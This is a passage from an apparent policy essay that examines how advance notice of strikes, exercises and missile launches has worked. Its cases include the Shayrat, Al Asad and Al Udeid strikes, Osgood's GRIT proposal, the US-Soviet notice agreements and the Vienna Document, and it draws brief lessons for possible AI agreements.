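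Some proposed limits for AI do badly by this standard. A ceiling on the FLOP in a training run is a matter of degree, and one ceiling is not a much more natural stopping place than another twice as high, though Schelling noticed that negotiators drift towards round figures. "No intrusions into the other side's nuclear command networks" is closer to "no gas" because it rules out a whole kind of action.

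Critics think Schelling expected too much of enemies. The politics blog Lawyers, Guns & Money (2005) discusses the idea of bombing a quarter of Hanoi and sparing the rest. The North Vietnamese were supposed to infer that the Americans could destroy the whole city but did not want to. The blog objects that neither the message nor the recipient is so unambiguous.

Small, declared steps can also add up to conquest, a method often called salami tactics. Suppose a country considers war as bad as losing three-tenths of its territory. If it considers each demand separately, it will not fight over one-tenth. An aggressor that takes one-tenth at a time, and truthfully announces each time how far it will go, will have the whole country after ten steps. Schelling argued that this is why borders matter so much. If the Soviet Union had let Western troops cross its frontier without a dramatic response,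 it would have admitted that its territory was open to a gradually expanding war. A rival may therefore believe a notice and still resist, because the notice covers only one step.

### Shayrat, 2017

On 7 April 2017 the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at Shayrat, a Syrian air base, three days after a chemical attack on the town of Khan Sheikhoun. Syria's ally Russia had personnel at the base. The Pentagon warned Russian forces over the deconfliction line, a channel the two militaries used to keep their aircraft apart. The Pentagon described the strike as a proportional response, aimed at the airfield the chemical attack had come from. *Russian Air Defense and the US Strike on Al-Shayrat* reports that the warning came two hours before the strike according to Russian accounts, and one hour before according to the American press.

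According to The Christian Science Monitor's *In wake of Syria airstrike, approval and criticism from US allies, rivals*, the Kremlin called the strike aggression against a sovereign state and suspended its agreement with the United States to exchange information about flights over Syria. The strike therefore damaged the arrangement that had made the warning easy. But Russia did not fire back, and it soon belittled the attack, claiming that only 23 missiles had reached the base. Anderson (2017), in *The Al-Shayrat Strikes and Escalation Control in Syria*, thinks Russia could save face because the Americans had warned it, avoided its people and chosen a target clearly linked to the offence. He was more worried by American politicians who wanted the strike to be a first step towards a larger war.

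Warning Russia in advance removed much of the military value of the US strike in Syria. PONARS Eurasia's *The US Airstrike in Syria and Russia* suggests that the Russians probably alerted the Syrians, who moved their best aircraft and left behind those under repair. Syrian planes were reportedly using the airfield again within a day.

China had made the opposite choice in Korea in 1950, when it sent in its troops secretly. Slantchev recalls in *Feigning Weakness* that this puzzled Schelling. If the troops had arrived early and openly, they might have persuaded the United Nations forces to stop where they were. China gained surprise by entering secretly, but gave up the chance to deter them.

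### Al Asad, 2020

Iran's warning before it attacked American forces in Iraq in January 2020 was vaguer. The United States had just killed Qassem Soleimani, the head of Iran's Quds Force. The Iraqi prime minister's office said, according to Dawn's *Iraq says Iran informed it of imminent missile attack on US forces*, that Iran sent a verbal message that its response had begun or would begin shortly and would be limited to places where American troops were. Iran did not name those places. It then fired 16 ballistic missiles, 11 of which landed at Al Asad, a large base in western Iraq.

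Nobody died, though doctors treated 109 Americans for traumatic brain injuries, according to the United States Institute of Peace. Iran's foreign minister announced immediately afterwards that his country had "concluded" its measures and did not seek war. President Trump tweeted "All is well!" and responded with sanctions rather than military retaliation.

Accounts differ on when the warning arrived. A senior American official told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the Iraqis had passed word many hours ahead (*U.S. officials knew Iranian missiles were coming hours in advance*, 2020), but Iraq said Iran's message arrived just before the missiles. In any case, American intelligence had seen the attack coming.

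The Americans also disagree about what Iran intended. Senior officials in Washington thought Iran had calibrated the strike to cause few casualties, but General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and commanders at the base thought it was meant to kill, according to *U.S. commanders at al-Asad base believe Iranian missile barrage was designed to kill* (Anchorage Daily News, 2020). The Iranian general responsible for the strike denied that it was meant to kill, while repeating a false claim that dozens of Americans had died, according to *US, Iraqi soldiers at air base 'had nearly eight hours advance warning'* (bne IntelliNews).

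General Frank McKenzie, who commanded American forces in the region, said in CBS News' *Who would live and who would die* that he waited until the Iranians had downloaded their last commercial satellite pictures of the day, then moved about half of the 2,000 troops out. He estimated that 100 to 150 Americans would otherwise have been killed or wounded, and he believed that deaths would have led the United States to retaliate. If he is right, the American troop movement, rather than Iranian restraint, kept the strike within the limit that mattered most, which was killing no Americans.

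### Al Udeid, 2025

Iran's next announced strike went more smoothly. In June 2025, after American aircraft had bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, Iran attacked Al Udeid, the main American base in Qatar. A regional source told Reuters, in a report carried by The Jerusalem Post, that Iran had informed Washington through two diplomatic channels some hours beforehand. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Iran Launches Missile Attack at Al Udeid*, the base was already empty when Iran fired 14 missiles at it, the same number as the bombs the Americans had dropped. AP's *Trump says Iran warned US before missile strike on base in Qatar* reported that Iran immediately pointed out the matching number and added that the base was outside populated areas.

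Trump thanked Iran for the "early notice" and called the attack "very weak", as CBS News reported in *Trump says Iran gave "early notice" about counterstrikes on U.S. base*. Within hours he announced a ceasefire between Iran and Israel. At a rally in July he described the warning as a respectful call in which Iran asked to take 14 shots and he told it to go ahead, according to TRT World (2025). Matching 14 bombs with 14 missiles is the kind of limit Schelling had in mind, because anyone could count them even though their effects were far from equal.

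Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs condemned Iran's strikes as "brazen aggression" and reserved the right to respond in kind (*Advisor to Prime Minister and Official Spokesperson for Ministry of Foreign Affairs*, 2025). The same spokesman told ABC 17 News that Doha had received intelligence from Washington but no direct warning from Iran. Reuters' sources contradicted him, and one told Landay and Ward that Iran had coordinated the strikes (*Iran briefed Qatar in advance of strikes on US bases, sources say*).

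Such disputes are often impossible to settle because both sides have motives to misreport. An attacker wants to look restrained, and a host government does not want to look as if it consented. When Israel bombed Doha that September, the White House claimed it had told Qatar the strike was coming, according to Asianet Newsable's *Qatar denies prior warning of Israeli strike, calls US claim baseless*. Qatar's prime minister said the bombs fell at 3.46 pm and the first American call came at 3.56, as Bernama reported in *Qatar PM Denies Claims of US Prior Notification Before Israeli Attack* (2025).

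### The Gulf in 2026

The pattern broke down when the United States joined Israel in an air war against Iran on 28 February 2026. The Jerusalem Post reported that Iranian drones and missiles hit American bases and civilian buildings across the Gulf states over the next two weeks. Iran's foreign ministry claimed to have notified Doha, which Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called "completely untrue" in *Advisor to Prime Minister and Spokesperson for Foreign Ministry* (2026). Iran later struck the Ras Laffan gas complex. Qatar's ministry condemned the strike in *Prime Minister and Minister of Foreign Affairs* (2026), describing the complex as a source of livelihood for the Qatari people. Even genuine notice would hardly have made that strike look limited.

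According to Iran International's *Trump was warned Iran could strike US allies*, Trump said nobody had expected Iran to attack the Gulf states, although American intelligence had listed it as a possible outcome. Iran had said before the 2025 strike that an American attack would make bases in the region legitimate targets. A general threat made long in advance is evidently no substitute for a notice that names a time and a place.

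By June 2026 the U.S. and Iran had an interim deal. They also had working deconfliction channels, a White House official told NPR (*Trump says the U.S. and Iran will meet in Qatar*, 2026). A weekend of tit-for-tat strikes still threatened the deal, The Irish Times reported (*Mediators intervene as tit-for-tat strikes threaten US-Iran interim deal*, 2026).

### India and Pakistan, 2025

India's strikes on Pakistan in May 2025 show that a state can immediately treat an action as aggression even when the attacker says it is limited. In April, gunmen had killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. Early on 7 May, India hit nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir that it described as militant camps. Its defence ministry called the strikes "focused, measured and non-escalatory" and said they had not targeted any Pakistani military facilities. Pakistan called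 them an act of war, reported dozens of civilian deaths and claimed to have shot down five Indian jets. Over the next three days, the two sides attacked each other with drones, artillery and missiles, and they were hitting each other's air bases by the time they agreed to a ceasefire on 10 May.

India's limit depended on a distinction between militant and civilian buildings that Pakistan rejected, so Pakistan could not see that India was keeping to it. Some targets were also in Punjab, Pakistan's heartland, far from the disputed territory. Simpler limits did hold, as neither army invaded the other country and neither side used nuclear weapons.

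Indian politicians then argued over when Pakistan had learned of the limits. The foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, said India had told Pakistan at the start of the operation that it was striking militants, not the military. The opposition leader Rahul Gandhi called this a crime, and the foreign ministry said the message had gone out after the strikes began. Warning an enemy can hurt leaders politically at home, which gives them a reason to warn late or to deny that they gave a warning.

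### The exercises before the invasion of Ukraine

Russia used announcements of a harmless purpose as cover for its 2022 invasion. From late 2021 it gathered well over 100,000 troops near Ukraine, denied any plan to invade and described the movements as training. Its joint exercise with Belarus had a published end date of 20 February 2022, and officials in both countries promised that the Russian troops would then leave. On 15 February Russia's defence ministry said some units were already returning to their bases. On 20 February Belarus announced that the exercise would continue, and on 24 February Russia invaded Ukraine, partly from Belarusian territory.

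A military exercise makes good cover for an invasion because it needs many of the same things, such as tanks and fuel, and gives troops a reason to be near the border. Ukraine asked Russia for an explanation under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency, but Russia ignored the request.

It is harder to say how many people believed the story. The American and British governments publicly predicted an invasion. French intelligence did not expect one, but General Thierry Burkhard, the chief of France's defence staff, told *Le Monde* that his services had thought the conquest of Ukraine would be monstrously costly. The French misjudged Russia's calculations, but that doesn't show they trusted its announcements. The end date turned out to be the most informative part of those announcements because everyone could see that Russia hadn't kept to it, but by then the invasion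 was only four days away.

### Osgood's plan for announced concessions

The psychologist Charles Osgood wanted governments to use advance notice to announce concessions. He called his plan Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-reduction, or GRIT, and set it out in 1962 in *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. One side makes a small concession without waiting for a bargain, and makes larger ones if its rival responds. His rules were roughly these:

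- Explain the whole policy at the start, so that the rival does not take the first concession for an accident or a trick.
- Announce each step publicly some time before taking it.
- Invite the rival to do something in return, without demanding it or prescribing what it should be.
- Carry out the step on schedule, whether or not the rival has promised anything.
- Continue for a considerable time even if nothing comes back.
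- Choose steps that are hard to misread and that the rival can check.
- Keep enough nuclear weapons to retaliate and enough conventional forces to answer an attack in kind.
- Take bigger risks only as the rival reciprocates.
- Vary the subject and location of the steps, so that they do not all weaken the same part of one's defences.

Keeping to the schedule is the part of the plan that reveals the most about a government's intentions. If a government acts only once its rival has promised something, it has made an ordinary bargaining offer, which an aggressor could also make. If it makes the concession regardless, it has to give something up, and the rival can watch it happen. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives Reduce Tensions* explains that Osgood kept the first steps small and reversible enough not to endanger the country. By starting with small concessions and making larger ones after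 each response, a government can also look for one that is large enough to convince its rival but not too dangerous to make, without having to calculate it in advance as in Kydd's model.

*Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit* (1961), a report of a talk to a disarmament group, describes Osgood's suggestion to make the American early-warning system work in both directions, to show that the United States did not intend to strike first.

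### Kennedy's announcement of 1963

On 10 June 1963 President Kennedy, who knew Osgood's book, announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere and would not resume unless another country did. *Strategic Reassurance* (The Diplomat, 2014) reports that Soviet newspapers with some 10 million readers printed the speech in full and that Moscow stopped jamming a Voice of America broadcast of it. The next day the Soviet Union dropped its objection to sending United Nations observers to Yemen. Within ten days the two governments had agreed to set up a hotline, and within two months they had a treaty banning all but underground tests. According to Russia Matters, both governments then announced cuts in military spending and in the production of nuclear material without negotiating them in detail.

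The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called this sequence "the Kennedy experiment". In his reading, symbolic gestures first lowered tension, which made negotiation possible. The thaw stalled in the autumn, partly because its speed alarmed America's allies and some Americans.

Kennedy's gesture may have started the thaw, or it may have given two governments that already wanted one a convenient way to begin. There is no comparison case that would separate its effect from other influences. The Cuban missile crisis had badly frightened both governments eight months earlier, and Kennedy's speech also announced that talks on a test ban would open in Moscow. Neither side gave up much under the test ban treaty, since both could go on testing underground. The New York Review of Books called disarmament negotiations a theatre of delusion and the treaty the outstanding example.

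### The nuclear initiatives of 1991

IAI's *Just GRIT and Bear It* counts the American initiative of 1991 as a second success for Osgood's approach, though it broke some of his rules. The first step was enormous, and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev heard about it only hours before the public did. On 27 September, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched tactical (short-range battlefield) nuclear weapons. It would also take nuclear weapons off surface ships and attack submarines and end the round-the-clock alert of its bombers. According to Koch's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (2018), none of these steps depended on a Soviet response, but Bush invited one.

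The next day, crews taxied their bombers away from the alert parking areas at all 11 Strategic Air Command bases (Koch 2012). On 5 October an American team landed in Moscow to argue for a positive reply and learned that Gorbachev would give one that evening. He matched most of Bush's measures and added some of his own. The American stockpile fell from 21,392 warheads in December 1990 to 10,979 four years later.

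The initiatives were only partly meant to reassure. After the failed coup of August 1991, Washington worried that Moscow would lose control of its warheads, and Koch thinks Gorbachev probably had a similar worry about those outside Russia. Several of the concessions also gave up little, since the Senate had just voted against funding three missile programmes that Bush cancelled. Koch attributes the initiatives to an extraordinary combination of circumstances and doubts that Washington and Moscow will use the method again.

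The Soviet promises were less clear than Bush's. Gorbachev undertook to destroy "some" naval weapons and move the rest to "central storage". Many Americans took this to mean depots far from the fleet, but it seems to have meant only that a different part of the defence ministry would control them. With no inspections, each side relied on the other's reports, and Russia's became steadily less informative until the exchange stopped. A speaker at the Carnegie Endowment (2000) cited this record as a caution against relying on unilateral cuts in long-range weapons. Yet everyone Koch interviewed for her study called the initiatives a success. The United States had been willing to make its own cuts alone, so it lost little by Russia's failure to keep its word.

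### What separates the cases

The most obvious difference between the strikes is in deaths. No Russians died at Shayrat and no Americans died at Al Asad or Al Udeid, while India's strikes killed people whom Pakistan counted as civilians. How tightly each attacker had defined its limits does not fully explain this difference. Iran promised nothing about casualties in its 2020 message, and India was quite specific about its targets in its statement. Advance notice saved lives mainly by letting people leave. For that, they needed hours of warning and the name of the place to be struck, and India gave neither.

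The other side also has to be able to check the limit itself. Washington could count 14 missiles, and Moscow could detect an atmospheric test or see bombers leave the runway. Pakistan could not verify that every building India hit belonged to militants, and nobody could tell from the position of Russia's tanks in early February 2022 whether Russia would withdraw them on the 20th.

Even a visible limit helps only if the other side is willing to stop. A senior official told The Philadelphia Inquirer that on the evening of the Al Asad attack, Trump told his commanders he did not want a war, and that he saw a way out when they told him there was reason to think the missiles had not been meant to kill. This evidence is unusually good, since historians more often see that a government took a way out and infer that it was looking for one, which makes the explanation circular.

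### How far a few famous cases can be trusted

Governments that announce their strikes are probably more cautious than those that don't, and caution alone might explain the calm that follows. Suppose cautious and reckless governments each carry out 50 strikes, and warnings have no effect on how they end. Cautious governments warn before 80% of their strikes, and 90% of their strikes end calmly. Reckless ones warn before 20%, and 30% end calmly. Of the 50 strikes with a warning, 39 end calmly (36 cautious and 3 reckless), or 78%. Of the 50 without one, 21 do, or 42%. This gap makes warnings look very effective, but it arises only because cautious governments, whose strikes more often end calmly, also warn more often.

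Governments can also show restraint after an attack without notice. Qatar says it had no notice before Israel bombed Doha in September 2025, and it did not strike back. Outsiders also seldom hear of private warnings that worked so well that neither government wanted to talk about them. A success rate therefore can't be calculated from these cases. They show that a government can absorb an announced attack without retaliating, and the testimony from 2020 shows how low casualties and an apparently limited purpose helped one president hold back. India's strikes and Russia's exercises show that stating a limit is not enough by itself.

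### Notice and ultimatum

In a reassuring notice, the sender says what it will do and where it will stop, whatever the receiver does, while in an ultimatum it says what it will do unless the receiver gives way. Reassurance succeeds if the receiver concludes that it is safe to wait, and an ultimatum succeeds if the receiver concludes that waiting is unsafe. An ultimatum may not be meant to succeed. In July 1914, Austria-Hungary gave Serbia 48 hours to accept demands that it expected Serbia to refuse.

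A single strike can involve both reassurance and a threat. In 2017 the United States used the deconfliction line to reassure Russia and the missiles to deter Syria from further chemical attacks. Kennedy's test halt was conditional, but he asked only that his rival stop testing too.

Combining a stated limit and a threat in one message to one receiver is riskier. Suppose a government tells its rival that it will disable one data centre and nothing else, provided the rival stops building others. The condition makes the limit last only as long as the rival obeys. Those who propose graded threats against AI projects have to expect the rival to prepare for the steps after the first.

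## What have advance-notice agreements required, and have they worked?

Under a standing agreement, governments promise to give notice of every action of a certain kind, so each knows what to expect and can tell when a notice is missing. Iran, by contrast, could decide whether to warn the United States before its strikes of 2020 and 2025. The United States and the Soviet Union began signing standing agreements after the Cuban missile crisis. European states added rules on troop exercises, and India, Pakistan and China later borrowed from both.

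| Agreement | What triggers notice | How long before | How it travels |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet hotline, 1963 | Nothing; leaders use it when they choose | No rule | Direct link between the two capitals |
| Accident Measures, 1971 | A nuclear accident, unidentified objects on warning systems, or a missile launch beyond one's own territory towards the other side | Immediately for incidents; "in advance" for launches | Hotline for urgent messages |
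| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Actions that endanger ships or aircraft on the high seas | 3 to 5 days | Public notices to airmen and mariners |
| Helsinki, 1975 | Manoeuvres with more than 25,000 troops | 21 days | Diplomatic channels |
| Stockholm, 1986 | Exercises with 13,000 troops or 300 tanks (observers at 17,000 troops) | 42 days | Diplomatic channels, in writing |
| US-Soviet missile launches, 1988 | Any launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile | 24 hours | Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers |
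| US-Soviet strategic exercises, 1989 | One major exercise with heavy bombers each year | 14 days | Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers |
| Vienna Document, 1999 and 2011 versions | Exercises with 9,000 troops or 250 tanks (observers at 13,000 troops) | 42 days | Written notice to all members |
| India-Pakistan missile tests, 2005 | Tests of surface-to-surface ballistic missiles | 72 hours before a five-day window | Foreign ministries and high commissions |
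| Russia-China launches, 2009 | Missiles with a range above 2,000 km fired towards the other side | 24 hours to 30 days | Confidential messages between governments |

None of these agreements sets a penalty for a missed notice. At most they provide for questions, meetings or inspections, and a government that receives no notice has to decide for itself how to interpret that.

### The hotline and the accident agreement

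During the Cuban missile crisis, one long letter from Khrushchev took about twelve hours to reach Kennedy in readable form. *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* recounts that the crisis made the need for quick contact between leaders obvious, and that the United States proposed communication links between major capitals in December 1962. The hotline opened the next year as a teletype rather than a telephone.

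President Lyndon Johnson used the Washington-Moscow hotline to give notice on 8 June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship *Liberty* during the Six-Day War. He told Moscow that American carrier aircraft were flying to the scene only to investigate. Soviet ships were shadowing the American fleet, so Moscow might otherwise have learned only that carrier aircraft had taken off towards a war zone. The line can also carry threats. President Obama used it in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin against using hackers to disrupt the American election, according to Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*.

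Under the Accident Measures Agreement, whose text appears in the U.S. State Department's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, each side must tell the other immediately about any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. Each must also report unidentified objects that its missile warning systems detect, and any signs of interference with those systems. A government that reports these things admits to an enemy that it doesn't know what it is looking at, which the enemy could use, but the other side gets a chance to explain before anyone acts. Both duties apply only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war, and the government that has the information decides whether it could.

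The agreement also requires notice of missile launches, but only of those that leave a country's territory in the direction of the other party. Tests that don't meet this condition can still cause alarm. In 1980 the Soviet Union test-fired four missiles from a submarine, and the American warning system projected that one was heading for the United States. Officials held an emergency conference to assess the threat (Maloney 2024, *Pursuing A Missile Pre-Launch Notification Agreement with China*).

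### Ships and missiles

By the late 1960s, American and Soviet warships were regularly harassing each other, and in May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed while making low passes near an American aircraft carrier off Norway. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement bans certain manoeuvres and gives crews a common set of signals. It also requires notice of dangerous activities, but the notice only has to identify the area to avoid. A navy can therefore clear an area for a missile test without disclosing the test.

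The history of these agreements comes largely from *Mitigating Miscalculation*, a 2026 study by Alberque, Pomper and colleagues for the Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii. They suggest that the sea agreement may have survived because the two navies negotiated it and run it themselves, which partly protects it from politics. Officers from both sides have met to review it nearly every year since it was negotiated.

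The 1988 agreement closed the gap in the rules on missiles by covering every launch of a long-range ballistic missile, whatever its direction. President Reagan had proposed this in 1982, but for years the Soviets refused to separate such measures from a full arms control treaty. They agreed to do so in May 1988, and the two governments signed the agreement that month, three years before they concluded the treaty.

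According to the U.S. State Department's text, the 1988 agreement requires each side to give the planned launch date, the launch area and the area where the warheads will land. Each side sends this notice through its Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, set up under a 1987 agreement. The notice is valid for four days, during which the sender can postpone or cancel the launch without sending another message. Because a submarine's position is secret, the notice for a launch at sea needs to name only a quarter of an ocean or a body of water such as a bay. The sender also decides the size of the landing area.

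A state notified of a missile launch can check the notice within minutes of liftoff, because its radars and satellites show where the missile came from and where it is going. A rival would have no comparable way to check whether an AI training run was serving its announced purpose.

Alberque and colleagues found no reported disruption of the 1988 agreement. Russia stopped implementing New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, in February 2023, but said it was still sending launch notices. In November 2024 it also notified Washington before firing a new missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. That notice concerned a real attack, and it helped the Americans by letting them know that the missile was not aimed at them. The notices are confidential, so outsiders rely mainly on the lack of complaints from either government to infer that both comply.

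### Armies in Europe

The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 asked 35 states to give notice of large military manoeuvres. It was a political promise with no legal force, and it covered Soviet territory only within 250 kilometres of the country's European borders. The Stockholm agreement of 1986 extended the zone to the Ural mountains and cut the troop threshold for notice by almost half. According to the U.S. State Department's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures and Disarmament*, the agreement also banned any exercise with more than 75,000 troops unless the host had forecast it two years earlier.

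The most important change was the right to inspect. The Soviet Union had wanted an agreement made up largely of declarations, while NATO wanted measures it could check. In late summer 1986 Moscow indicated it would accept inspectors on its soil, and the conference soon adopted a rule that no state could refuse an inspection.

The Vienna Document, first agreed in 1990, lowered the thresholds again. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document*, an exercise requires notice if it reaches any one of 9,000 troops, 250 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces. The notice states the exercise's purpose and dates, which units will take part and how many tanks they will bring. Members can also ask about unusual, unannounced activity. Under the 1999 text, published by the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE, 2005), a state must answer such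 a question within 48 hours. If the answer doesn't satisfy the state that asked, that state can call a meeting within another 48 hours, and either side can bring in all the other members.

Between 1992 and 2012, members made an average of about 90 inspections and 45 evaluation visits a year under these rules.

### Just under the limit

Belarus and Russia declared 12,700 troops for Zapad 2017, their joint exercise that September. This was well above the threshold for advance notice but 300 below the 13,000 that would have obliged them to invite observers from every member state. Few Western officials believed the figure. Germany's defence minister, Ursula von der Leyen, said more than 100,000 were taking part, and some analysts expected Russia to leave forces in Belarus afterwards or attack Ukraine.

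The rules made it easy to be suspicious because they count the troops in a "single activity" under a single operational command, so a government can hold several exercises at once and report each separately. Belarus invited observers from seven nearby countries, and both hosts invited NATO to visitors' days, but NATO's secretary general said that attending a visitors' day was not real monitoring.

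After the exercise, Western estimates fell much closer to the official number, and a Swedish officer who observed it reported 12,400 troops. The declaration may have been honest, at least about the forces it counted, but it reassured hardly anyone. A number just below a threshold looks chosen to avoid scrutiny, and without proper observers a rival can't tell a small exercise from a large one that the host has divided up on paper.

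Governments can also avoid giving 42 days' notice by surprising their own troops. Under both the Stockholm and Vienna texts, if the troops involved get no warning of an exercise, notice is due only when it begins. This exemption lets commanders test whether their units are ready, but it also lets a government move a large force towards a border before notifying its neighbours. By 2020 Russian and Western forces were both holding more of these snap exercises.

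Russia broke the rules more openly in early 2022, while describing its build-up around Ukraine as training. In January it refused a planned Latvian inspection, citing the pandemic, although its own officers had recently inspected Latvia. On 10 February Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania asked Belarus for details of its exercise with Russia, and Belarus answered that the numbers were below the threshold. Ukraine formally questioned Russia on 11 February. Russia did not reply within the 48-hour limit, skipped the meeting that Ukraine called for 15 February, and invaded on 24 February.

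Russia's silence is easier to interpret in hindsight, because an invasion followed. In April 2021 Russia had also left Ukraine's questions unanswered and skipped the meeting, but it did not invade that spring. A neighbour who took that earlier silence as proof of an imminent attack would have been wrong. The procedure revealed that Russia was unwilling to explain itself, but not what it was going to do.

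### Messages that did not get through

On 25 January 1995 scientists launched a research rocket from the Norwegian coast to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia and other countries weeks earlier, but nobody passed the message to the crews of Russia's early-warning radars. Alberque and colleagues write that Russian officers mistook the rocket for an attack by American submarine-launched missiles. The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Within minutes it was clear that the rocket was heading away from Russia. Specialists disagree about how close this came to disaster, but there is little doubt that the failure lay in how the warning was passed on within Russia. If Norway had needed confirmation from the radar station, it would have learned before the launch that the crews had not been told.

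On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile, which flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistani airspace and crashed. A hotline had linked the two countries' directors of military operations for about half a century, but India did not use it and acknowledged the launch only two days later. Their 2005 agreement did not require notice because it covers only planned tests of ballistic missiles. Alberque and colleagues call the episode one of the most serious recent crises between the two countries and report that some Pakistani leaders still think India fired the missile deliberately. In May 2025, the same two offices used the hotline to arrange a ceasefire.

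Before a planned event such as the Norwegian launch, the sender has time to make sure the message reaches the right people. After an accident, the sender may have only minutes to find out what happened and decide how much to admit. India would have helped Pakistan more by calling immediately to say that something had gone wrong and that it did not yet know why.

### China's selective record

China gives notice of missile launches to only some of its rivals. Most of the long-range missiles it tests fly north or north-east, towards Russia, and Russia spent years pressing for warning of them. The agreement the two countries signed in October 2009 requires notice before a launch and again within 48 hours after it. However, each side could withhold one advance notice during the first five years and can now withhold two a year.

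Although the agreement is meant to prevent alarm, this provision lets China keep some launches secret without breaking its word. It also gives Russia a reason not to panic over an occasional unannounced launch, but Russia can infer less from the absence of a notice than it could if every launch required one. In 2020 the two governments extended the agreement to December 2030.

China has avoided a similar agreement with the United States. Alberque and colleagues suggest several reasons. Notice might help American intelligence work out where to look, and it would draw attention to how many tests China conducts. In 2021 China fired more ballistic missiles in tests than the rest of the world combined. China also seldom tests towards the east, so it has had less need to explain itself to Washington than to Moscow. It may also think that safer encounters would encourage American forces to take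 more risks near its coast. If it wants American ships to stay away, it therefore has some reason to keep encounters dangerous.

The existing US-China arrangements reflect this reluctance. China rejected a version of the 1972 sea agreement, saying it implied hostility between the two countries. A 1998 maritime agreement mainly commits them to hold meetings. The rules for a telephone link between the two defence ministries require 48 hours' warning of a call except in an emergency, and many attempts to use the link have failed. A 2014 memorandum covers advance notice of major military activities but does not require either side to give it.

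China also suspends contact to show displeasure. In August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, it cut off military talks while holding large exercises and firing missiles around the island. Apart from two telephone calls, it refused senior military contact until President Biden met Xi Jinping in November 2023. Alberque and colleagues quote a US defence department report that describes such contacts as a Chinese tool for rewarding or punishing the United States. A channel used this way is likely to close when a misunderstanding would be most dangerous.

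On 25 September 2024, China fired an intercontinental missile more than 11,000 kilometres over the Pacific, its first such test over that ocean since 1980. According to Maloney, it gave 24 hours' notice to the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the Japanese coast guard. French Polynesia complained that nobody had told it. A Pentagon spokesperson called the notice "a step in the right direction", and the United States notified China of its own missile test that November. The exchange looks like a small example of the reciprocation Osgood hoped for, though neither government promised to repeat it. Alberque and colleagues think China was more open than usual because the launch was so out of the ordinary and it feared angering its neighbours.

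China has made stronger notice commitments on its land border with India than it has at sea or in space. The two countries give each other 15 days' notice of exercises with 5,000 or more troops near their disputed border, and they report military flights that come within 10 kilometres of it. These rules did not prevent the deadly clash in the Galwan Valley in 2020, which grew out of a confrontation between troops at the border rather than an exercise or a flight.

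### Do narrow agreements last longer?

Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements between two states last, while broad and intrusive ones often fail. Their main example of failure is the Joint Data Exchange Center, which the United States and Russia agreed in June 2000 to build in Moscow. Sixteen Americans and 19 Russians were to work there together around the clock, sharing what each country's warning systems detected. If such a centre had been operating when the Norwegian rocket was launched, an American officer could have told a Russian colleague in the same room that no American submarine had fired.

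The centre never opened. The Bush administration prioritised missile defence, which Russia opposed, and the two sides also argued about funding, liability and taxes. Russia refused to implement a companion agreement on launch notices while the United States went ahead with plans for missile defence in Europe. Talks continued under President Obama, but the governments abandoned the project after Russia violated a treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Maloney writes that the agreements of 2000 carried forward into New START, but the Pacific Forum history is more detailed and more convincing.

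The Hague Code of Conduct of 2002, the broadest arrangement, asks its roughly 150 members to give notice of missile and space launches. China, Pakistan, North Korea and Iran are not members. Russia stopped sending notices in 2008, complaining that the United States was not complying. The United States began sending them in 2010.

The pattern has exceptions, some of them in the study itself. The 2005 agreement between India and Pakistan is modest and bilateral, yet each side complains that the other has missed notices. The Vienna Document produced regular inspections for two decades, even though it is intrusive and has 57 members. The dispute over missile defence might have stopped even a less ambitious data centre. Elsewhere in their report, Alberque and colleagues say that success depends less on technical design than on political willingness to reduce risks, which fits these cases better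 than a rule about size.

Narrow agreements also survive more easily because they require so little. If notices are short and reveal nothing secret, the parties can keep sending them during almost any quarrel, but their effect on the risk of war could still be small.

### Did notice make anyone safer?

Governments that sign such agreements may be more cautious than others to begin with, so peace between two signatories does not show that the agreement helped. Marie-France Desjardins raised this objection in *Rethinking Confidence-Building Measures* (1996) and warned against overselling the whole approach. She argued that enthusiasts credited Europe's agreements with improving relations, when improving relations had done much to make the agreements possible. The Stockholm conference supports her case, since it spent its first eighteen months arguing about its purpose and succeeded only after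 Gorbachev had come to power and accepted inspection.

Dan Lindley's *Promoting Peace with Information* (2007) examined cases in which international bodies supplied information to rivals, from the great-power meetings of nineteenth-century Europe to United Nations peacekeeping. He found that this information could calm unfounded fears and rumours, but its effects were often modest. It added little where the parties already had good intelligence of their own, as Israel and Syria did on the Golan Heights. In nineteenth-century Europe, better information sometimes kept the peace by making threats clearer rather than by reassuring rivals.

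Neither study can show how many wars notice has prevented, because a false alarm that never happened leaves no record. The near misses offer somewhat better evidence. In 1980 American officers held an emergency conference over a Soviet test. The 1988 rules would have given them the launch and landing areas a day beforehand. In 1995 Norway had sent notice of its launch, but the Russian crews had not received it. In both cases, knowing that the launch was a test would have answered the officers' question. These cases support the modest claim that notice reduces false alarms, but they are much weaker evidence on whether it changes what governments think of each other.

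In the 2020s, Russia ignored its duties to Ukraine under the Vienna Document but kept notifying the United States of its missile launches, even while waging war on Ukraine, which the Americans were arming. Russia had a strong interest in preventing the United States from mistaking a test for a nuclear attack, but none in helping Ukraine understand an invasion force. Goodwill can't explain the difference, since Russia had little towards either country.

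## What do experiments and simulated crises show?

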